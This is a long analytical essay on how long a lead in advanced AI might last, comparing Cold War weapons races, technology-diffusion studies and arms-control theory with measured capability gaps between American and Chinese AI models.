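Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of six technologies that the superpowers competed over during the Cold War. The version below leaves out most of the smaller powers. The multiple-warhead missiles in the last row can send each warhead to a different target.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap between them | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
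| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months | 1967 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month | 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months | 1971 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months | 2007 |

Bostrom concludes that important technology projects typically lead their rivals by a few months to a few years. He thinks a lead of that size would let one project complete the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence before its rival began it if the transition took days or weeks, but not if it took decades. For transitions of intermediate length, the outcome depends on when progress speeds up. If the transition takes a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before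 its rival enters the fast phase.

The table is a weak basis for predicting how long a lead in AI would last. Both superpowers badly wanted all six technologies and were already working on them, which helps explain the short gaps. China's versions came 12 to 42 years after the first. Bostrom's dates also mix standards. He lists the Soviet hydrogen bomb under 1953, but the 36-month gap fits only the two-stage bomb of 1955. He dates missiles by their entry into service, which puts the United States first, but dating them by test flights would put the Soviet Union first by 15 months. The problem is larger for stealth, where China was 34 years behind the F-117 but only 12 behind the F-22.

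Secrets that held are also missing from the historical record because, as Ellis explains, intelligence agencies normally reveal a discovery only when they can gain nothing more from keeping it secret. GCHQ published its work two decades after others had rediscovered it, and Coppersmith wrote about IBM's after Biham and Shamir had made the method public. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, an NSA director claimed that his agency had also discovered public-key methods, but outsiders have had no comparable papers to check.

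Suppose that five secrets last 4 years and another five last 40. A historian who looks after 20 years will find only the first five, and may conclude that secrets last about 4 years. The opposite error occurs when rivals do not want a technology. The Soviet military's lack of interest in stealth, for example, made the American lead look harder to overcome than it was. Nobody knows how large either error is, so an average of the known cases would be misleading.

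### Whether AI is more like stealth or cryptography

The methods used to build AI are the part of the technology most like public-key cryptography. Many can be explained in a few pages, and thousands of researchers in companies and universities are looking for improvements. Bostrom also considered mathematical discoveries a closer comparison than weapons, because such discoveries don't need new factories. A laboratory that keeps a better training method secret should therefore expect others to find it within a few years, even if its security is perfect.

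The most advanced chips are more like fighter engines, because the few companies that make them depend on specialized suppliers and on skills their engineers have built up over decades. China's trouble with engines suggests that money and stolen designs might not produce equally good chips quickly. Large training runs also involve tacit skill, but it spreads more easily than skill in building stealth aircraft, because AI researchers often change employers and work mostly on computers.

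None of these cases is a good match for a finished AI model, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the working product. Bostrom thought a rival might need many months to switch to the leader's approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter on KatjaGrace's reading guide, asked why a government that had the leader's code could not simply run it. Another commenter, DanielFilan, suggested that the government might take time to accept that its own approach was losing, or that its computers might not suit the code. These obstacles are real but much smaller than the ones China faced with the F-22.

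AI could also weaken the barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe. They argued in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design but not replace them. But if future systems learn the tacit skills of a weapons laboratory, a thief could copy in a single file the experience now spread across thousands of engineers. The thief would still have to build the factories and test the aircraft, so the leader would keep its advantage in weapons longer than its advantage in the AI that designed them.

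## Statistical studies of arms races and of the spread of technology

Historians mostly write about the races and inventions that turned out to matter, so famous cases can mislead readers about how often rivals race and how long a lead usually lasts. A dataset avoids some of this bias because it applies one rule to every country it covers. But the rule must be simple enough to apply to two centuries of records, and the cases it identifies may differ a good deal from a race to build a single decisive invention.

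### Arms races and war

Political scientists usually look for arms races in military budgets and troop numbers. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified conventional arms races from 1816 to 1993 between strategic rivals, which are states that see each other as threatening competitors. Under a common rule in this research, two states are racing if both increase their military spending or the size of their forces by at least 8% a year for three years running, or about 26% in total. The number of races a study finds therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold.

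Earlier studies started with military disputes and checked whether an arms race preceded them. That method misses races that prevented disputes. Suppose ten pairs of rivals race, nine avoid disputes because each side fears the other, and the tenth pair has a dispute that becomes a war. A researcher who examines only disputes will find one race and one war. Gibler and colleagues therefore identified races without regard to whether a dispute followed. They found that racing rivals were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, with no sign that races had a deterrent effect.

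This doesn't prove that racing causes war, because hostility could cause both. In the invented example below, racing has no effect on the chance of war, but bitter rivals race more often than mild ones.

| | Chance of war | Pairs that race | Pairs that do not race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Mild rivals | 5% | 8 | 72 |
| Expected number of wars | | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Wars per 100 pairs | | 19 | 8 |

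Pairs of states in an arms race fight more than twice as often as other pairs, although none of them fights because of the race. A government that expects a war will also arm for it, so the expectation of war could cause the race.

Gibler and colleagues tried to address this by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps. Arms races were still associated with both. But their model can correct only for the kinds of hostility it includes, and two governments may know things about each other that no dataset records. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found in *Just Part of the Game?* that races go together with war mainly in established rivalries. If weapons alone made war more likely, races between other states should have the same effect, so this result suggests that rivalry explains much of the association. Most of the years in these datasets also came before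 nuclear weapons, which changed how destructive a war between great powers would be.

A later study, *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, treats racing as a costly way for uncertain rivals to reveal information to each other. A sense of threat is not enough to explain a race, because both sides would save money by settling their disagreement before buying weapons. In the study's tests, races were most likely where the rivals were competing over something important. A contest over superintelligence would seem to fit, since the stakes look enormous and a rival's progress is hard to judge from outside.

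But military budgets are a poor way to detect such a contest. Even the Manhattan Project was a small share of total American war spending. Much of the money for advanced AI comes from private companies and does not appear in military budgets, so two states could race hard for superintelligence while their defence spending stayed flat.

Budgets can also suggest a race where there is none. China's military spending grew tenfold between 1991 and 2017, or roughly 9% a year, which is above the usual threshold. Some of that growth was a response to the United States, but China's economy was also growing very fast. Researchers can search the historical record for evidence that each side was reacting to the other, but governments seldom state their motives plainly. Nioutsikos argues that research on Greece and Turkey, one of the most studied pairs of rivals, has reached a stalemate because motivation,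 which distinguishes an arms race from two separate military build-ups, is very hard to capture in data.

These studies show that rivals sometimes race and that rivals that race are more dangerous to each other than those that do not. They do not reliably establish how often states race for a new invention.

### How long technologies take to spread

Economists have better data on the spread of civilian technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The technologies included steamships, railways, electricity, cars, personal computers and the internet.

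For most countries, no one recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 American patent, they estimate adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

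The model fits the Japanese shipping figures badly because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole merchant fleet. In nearly a third of the cases, the model implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it, and Comin and Hobijn left those cases out.

Newer technologies have spread faster. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country at 47 years. Steam and motor ships took 118 years to reach the average country, cars 46, personal computers 14 and the internet 8. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

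Part of the drop in lags for the newest technologies comes from how the sample was built. The data end in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of figures for each country. A country that began using the internet in 1998 could not be included, so the sample left out the longest internet lags. The trend is still real, because it was almost as steep before 1950, when the cut-off mattered much less.

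Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They found an average lag of 41 years. Their trend lines imply that an invention of 1850 took about 32 years to reach a typical advanced economy and about 65 to reach a typical developing one, while an invention of 1950 took about 16 and 19 years. Fourth-generation mobile networks, introduced in 2009, took only 2 years on average.

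These lags run from the date of invention to adoption in each country, so they don't measure the gap between countries. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years, with four fifths of the countries between 36 and 38 years. The data on electric cars begin only in 2010, so the lags may actually vary more. Nearly every country waited decades for the technology to become practical and then adopted it at about the same time. An average lag of 37 years is therefore compatible with one country leading another by only a year or two.

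### Averages and the strongest rival

An average over more than a hundred countries is weak evidence about the strongest rival. The 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn compares some individual countries with the average. The table converts their figures into years between a technology's invention and its estimated adoption in each country.

| Technology | Average country | United States | Britain | Japan | Gap between first and last of the three |
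|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 118 | 25 | 42 | 113 | 88 |
| Telephone | 54 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Electricity | 57 | 20 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Cars | 46 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Personal computer | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Mobile phone | 15 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Internet | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The personal computer took 14 years to reach the average country, but Britain was only 2 years behind the United States and Japan only 3. Japan adopted steamships more than a century late because it industrialized late, but it had mostly caught up by the time of electricity. Britain was the first to adopt electricity and Japan the first to adopt mobile phones, so a country that leads in most technologies can still come second in an important one.

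Even these gaps are only a rough guide to the United States and China. Britain and Japan were American allies when the personal computer spread and could buy the machines, whereas the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. The draft gives no separate figures for China or the Soviet Union.

Figures per head can exaggerate how far behind a large rival is. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Around 2000, about a third of countries used fewer personal computers per head than the United States had in 1981. By the same method, China's income per head in 2000 matched that of the United States in 1894, a lag of 106 years. Yet China had built hydrogen bombs and satellites by 1970. A large, poor country can concentrate its best people and much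 of its money on a few projects, so a rival can learn nothing about those projects from the average citizen's lack of a telephone.

Researchers have also estimated how fast gaps close once both countries have a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that differences in use shrink by about 4% a year, so a gap halves in about 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, they have shrunk three times as fast as for older ones. In Sytsma's model of two competing economies, a technology gap that closed at 5% a year was slow enough for the leader to pull away. It would be a mistake to use the 4% figure in that model, because it covers many countries that had neither the means nor an urgent reason to catch up, and because it measures how much a country uses a technology, while Sytsma's diffusion rate concerns how good the technology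 is.

AI products have spread much faster than anything in these datasets. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries worldwide, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. But those users relied on computers controlled by an American company that could cut them off, and using the product did not teach them how to build it. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence that a rival government could soon have an equivalent system.

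### Who adopts a military innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. He argues that to adopt an innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and fight. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. He measures an innovation's spread from the point when its first user shows what it can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

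Horowitz chose four cases that make different demands.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

Expensive innovations tend to strengthen the countries that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change should give the first user a longer lead, because rivals can't buy the change. Suicide bombing, for example, costs very little, and al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA in Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country never did. Horowitz thinks their established ways of working made the switch too hard.

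The aircraft carrier is his clearest example of a long lead. The ship is expensive, and a navy also needs suitable aircraft, escort ships, trained crews and a way of fighting that combines them. After the Second World War, the technology spread much more widely than the ability to use it in war. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book, adds that the Soviet navy had money and expertise but never built a carrier as capable as the American ones.

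Most countries did not try to acquire aircraft carriers. Albert Chavez, reviewing Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reports Horowitz's finding that they preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can sink a carrier for much less than it costs to build one. Others relied on an alliance with the United States. The American lead in carriers has lasted for decades, but rivals can threaten the carriers without matching them, which a count of the countries that own carriers would not show.

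The theory has weaknesses. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* points out that Horowitz defines success with carriers so strictly that France counts as a failure, although it operates a carrier with catapults, like the American ones. A looser definition would shorten the American lead. The review also finds organizational capacity so vague a concept that the argument can become circular, with a state's success taken as evidence of the capacity that is supposed to explain it. Horowitz does offer separate measures, such as how much a military spends on experiments and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. He expects older organizations to be more rigid, but the reviewer replies that some may have survived because they adapt well. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics argue that a terrorist group's size would be a better measure of its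 flexibility than its age.

He also says little about how badly a state wants the innovation. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries, while South Korea gave up its programme under American protection. A government that feared domination by a rival with superintelligence would probably make sacrifices that an average adopter would not, so the theory may overestimate how long the rival's lead would last.

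The theory's implications for superintelligence depend on how people would use it. Horowitz expects a technology with civilian uses to cost armed forces less, because the civilian market pays for much of it. If a superintelligent system could also plan operations and run existing equipment with few changes to the army, it would resemble nuclear weapons in his theory: a rich rival could catch up quickly once it had a working copy. If the benefits came only after armies had retrained their officers and replaced their equipment, it would resemble the aircraft carrier. The lead could then last for decades, but the first state to build the system might not be the one that reorganized fastest.

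In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine more than with any particular weapon. He mainly discusses narrow systems that do one kind of task, so the comparison may not apply to a system that can do nearly all cognitive work.

### Invention and wide adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the same comparison with electricity to challenge the idea that the first inventor wins. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries, shift power towards the country that spreads them most widely. Such technologies take decades to have their full effect. In his view, the outcome depends on how many ordinary engineers and technicians a country has to adapt these technologies to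 each trade.

Ding contrasts this with the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. He tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain became the leading economy. Ding attributes this less to its famous inventions than to its large supply of mechanics, who could install and improve machines in many trades.
- In the second, before the First World War, Germany dominated new science-based industries such as synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economic power. Ding's explanation is that it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
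- In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, which also had more people trained to use and program them.

The Japanese case is particularly useful because the two theories predict different results. If dominance in new industries were enough, Japan should have kept rising. But with only three cases, other explanations are possible. Japan also had a banking crisis and an ageing population, and the United States before 1914 had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources.

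If Ding is right about AI, a state that builds an advanced system six months early gains little from the lead, and a rival that puts the technology to use faster could overtake it. A government would then do better to train people and help ordinary firms adopt AI than to race to be first.

The main objection is that superintelligence might remove the bottleneck on which Ding's theory depends. Unlike electricity, which could not train electricians or redesign a factory, a superintelligent system could do much of the work of the engineers who adapt a technology to each industry, and it could work on every industry at once. Power stations and factories would still take time to build, but the decades that people once spent learning could shrink to months. But a follower with a copy of the system would have the same help, so faster adoption does not by itself favour the leader.

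Ding also explains economic power over several decades, while Aschenbrenner fears that a state could use a lead of months to disarm its rivals. The leading state may not need to spread the technology through its economy to do that. Ding's history includes no example of a technology used this way, and his theory neither supports nor rules out the possibility. His theory is a stronger argument against racing for long-term prosperity than against racing for a sudden military victory.

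### Dual-use technology and arms control

A technology that spreads through the whole economy is also harder to limit by treaty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) examine why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses to some degree, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They point to two features that vary between technologies.

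The first is how easily an inspector can distinguish military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so a rival can count battleships from a distance. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines may look much like one that grows them for weapons, so an inspector would have to go inside and examine its work closely.

The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces. Inspecting an isolated technology reveals little else, but inspecting a deeply integrated one can expose trade secrets and unrelated military weaknesses. States therefore have to weigh detecting violations against disclosing too much about themselves.

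| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Inspectors need little access, and access reveals little | Access would reveal a lot, but inspectors need little of it |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Inspectors need close access, but it reveals little else | Inspectors need close access, and it reveals a lot |

Vaynman and Volpe compared arms control efforts across modern weapons technologies and found that agreement is least likely when a technology is widely used and its military form is hard to recognize from outside. States can manage either problem alone. They can accept intrusive inspections if the industry is isolated, and they can limit a widely used technology if its military form is obvious from outside.

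Their evidence is an association across a limited number of technologies, and judging how easy each is to distinguish takes some interpretation. States may also refuse an agreement because they expect to win the competition, no matter what inspectors could see. But the theory explains why a ban can fail even when both sides want one, which a simple prisoner's dilemma does not.

Advanced AI seems to belong in the bottom right-hand case. Changing a model's instructions is enough to switch it from civilian to military work. Companies and armed forces also use AI for so many purposes that an inspector with full access would learn a great deal about both. Large data centres are easier to count than models, so an agreement to limit computing power would need less intrusive checks than one to limit what models do. However, a limit on computing power would become less effective as methods improved.

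## Measured gaps between AI developers, and how AI advances spread

AI companies sell access to their models, and outsiders test each new one within days, so researchers can measure the gap between leader and follower far more precisely than anyone could for bombs or stealth aircraft. In December 2026, most measurements put the best Chinese models about three to seven months behind the best publicly available American models. These measurements leave out anything the leading companies have built but not released.

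Many of the figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on computers their owners control. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so these figures also roughly compare the two countries.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by taking its score on an index of AI ability and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

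The size of the lag depends on the date used to measure it. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November. On Raschka's index, the model was 52 days behind when it went on sale, 64 when anyone could download it and 93 by 3 December. The last figure rises by one every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The 52-day figure is the most relevant for comparing what the two countries can build, since Moonshot clearly had the model by 23 October.

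The measured lag between American and Chinese models also depends on which model one starts from. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 143 that December. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 139 on 20 January 2025. The lag is 34 days if one counts back from R1 to the first American model that was at least as good, o1, but 130 days if one counts forward from o1-mini to the first Chinese model that matched it, R1.

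Chinese models are further behind at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models' hacking ability, partly on simulated computer networks. On three of these networks, AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights five months after that.

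The table collects the main estimates. They use different tests and definitions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at release (Raschka) | 71 days |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release (Raschka) | 130 days |
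| Most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 at release (Raschka) | 95 days |
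| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days |

Epoch AI finds that American companies made every frontier model from 2023 to 2025. SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 2, released in mid-2023, as the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. Since 2024 the lag behind the frontier in general ability has varied between about two and four months, with no clear trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the lag in hacking shrank and has since stayed roughly level.

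Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) implies that open-weight models will soon catch up with closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can finish by how long they take skilled people. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, and this gap would close in about 11 months if both trends continued. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four over a similar period, so two fitted curves are not enough to support the forecast.

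According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Such a percentage is hard to interpret. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% less than the leader and Ergo scored 12% less, but these small differences correspond to gaps of three and six months.

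### What public scores leave out

A company can raise its model's score on a well-known test by training it on similar problems, without making it equally good at other work. Results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, vary widely by test. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the model came third on a leading general index and first in a ranking of website coding. Of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5.

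The same month, AISI and its American counterpart tested the model's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a complete attack when given a known flaw in a program. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

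Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study that used another unusual test, in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it, compared with four months on the general index. Training for popular tests could explain this pattern, but American companies may also have put more work into hacking and vision.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for measuring how long a national lead lasts. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January but tests it for safety until July, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The public gap is one month, but the real gap is seven. When leaders become more cautious about releasing models, the public gap shrinks even if the follower is no closer. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores on his index earlier with private models.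 The follower may have private models too, so the public gap could also overstate the real one, but American companies have openly held back strong models.

Safeguards can also lower the leading models' scores. Mozilla notes that the general index scored the public versions of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fall back to another model for some requests. A government with direct access to the models would not face that restriction.

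### How advances reach followers

Published research becomes available to everyone at once. The best-known case is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Developers behind the leaders also publish useful work. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot described a change to the transformer that let a model match an ordinary transformer with 20% less training computation, and American companies could read the paper too.

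People who change companies take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first public model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October 2026 the two companies shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Experienced staff can therefore rebuild the leader's abilities within a few years, but it is unclear how much of Anthropic's success came from what they knew, because investors also gave the company billions of dollars. It is also much easier for staff to move between two companies in San Francisco than between rival countries.

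Open-weight release eliminates the first-copy lag for everyone with suitable hardware. Much of this spread is now from China to the United States. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives an example from the report. Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles about 80,000 interactions a day, runs on a version of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, although Airbnb had not paid any Chinese developer.

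Dangerous abilities spread the same way. The chairs write that removing a downloaded model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Smaller open-weight models take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

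The recipient of an open-weight model gets a finished product but not the means to make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A country that relied on such releases could therefore stay close behind the leading developers for years, then fall further behind if the releases stopped. The House chairs write that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

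Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model without its owner's consent. DeepSeek tested the method by training a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The smaller model then solved 73% of the questions in a hard mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 47% when it was trained directly on problems by trial and error.

According to the House chairs, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

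The chairs conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. Nobody has published a measurement of that share. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms and design, and distillation alone would not easily explain why the model came first in website coding. The share matters a great deal for how long a lead would last, because if distillation is the main reason the gap is small, a leader could widen it by keeping its best models private.

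Stealing model weights would give a follower even more, but there is little public evidence of such theft. The best-documented loss of weights was a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. Known espionage cases have involved other information. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese companies. No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model, but this is weak evidence that none has, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might not notice.

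Security cannot stop AI advances from spreading through independent discovery. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It withheld the training method and hid most of the models' reasoning from users. After 130 days, DeepSeek released R1 and a paper explaining its own method. Interconnects points out that DeepSeek did this faster than many American companies. However, OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The case is therefore a mixture of independent discovery and imitation, as most such cases probably are.

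### Chips and data centres

Computing hardware spreads much more slowly than software. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If both countries' capacity grows at that pace, this roughly sevenfold gap puts China about two years behind, several times its lag in AI models.

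The difference shows up when companies put their models to use. Moonshot's first-copy lag was about three months, but *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko suggests that releasing the weights was practical for Moonshot because other organizations could then run the model on their own machines. American companies also run short of capacity, so this episode proves little by itself.

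American policy accounts for part of the hardware gap. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, to sell them to China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost and with more defects. The restrictions have changed over time. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its stronger chips.

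The restrictions have not kept Chinese models far behind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the American company xAI used almost a hundred times as much computation to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, as DeepSeek used to train V3.1, released that August. Both models scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek had better methods, made good use of other companies' discoveries, or both. Grok 3's training may have been unusually wasteful, but the example shows that a follower can make up for a very large shortage of hardware within months.

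It is harder to say what would have happened without the restrictions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests Chinese models would have been better without the ban. But the chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. Some of the sevenfold gap would exist anyway, because American companies spend far more on data centres.

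Hardware could matter more in future than these results suggest. Training one good model takes a small part of a country's computing capacity, but a government using AI to run its factories, design its weapons and do its research would need as many copies as possible. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times the hardware, that country could run about seven times as many copies. If those copies did AI research, its models might also start to improve faster than the other country's.

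### From months to capability

The same lag in months matters more when progress is faster. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which means the same result takes a sixth as much computation a year later. At that rate, a leader whose methods are three months ahead gets 6^(3/12), or about 1.6, times as much from the same hardware, and one seven months ahead gets 6^(7/12), or about 2.8, times as much.

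The table shows what happens if AI research makes progress ten times faster.

| Leader's advantage from better methods | 3-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Ten times faster, same lag | 88 times | About 35,000 times |
| Ten times faster, lag a tenth as long | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |

In the middle row, as in Kokotajlo's case of rivals who keep everything secret, the lag stays at three months, but those three months contain as much progress as 30 months do now. Thirty months separate GPT-4 from the best models of September 2025, although the improvement between them also reflects more hardware. In the bottom row, the follower catches up in about nine days instead of three months, and the leader gains nothing from the faster pace.

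The calculation attributes the whole lag to methods, although a model's score also depends on hardware and data. It also depends on steady progress and on efficiency continuing to improve without running into limits. The factor of 88 would fall to 16 if efficiency rose only threefold a year, and would grow to about 316 if it rose tenfold. A factor of 88 means that the follower would need 88 times as much hardware to match the leader, not that the leader's system is 88 times as intelligent or its owner 88 times as powerful.

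A lead in hardware multiplies a lead in methods. At the present pace of progress, a developer with seven times its rival's computing capacity and a three-month lead in methods could do about 11 times as much AI work, with most of that advantage coming from its chips.

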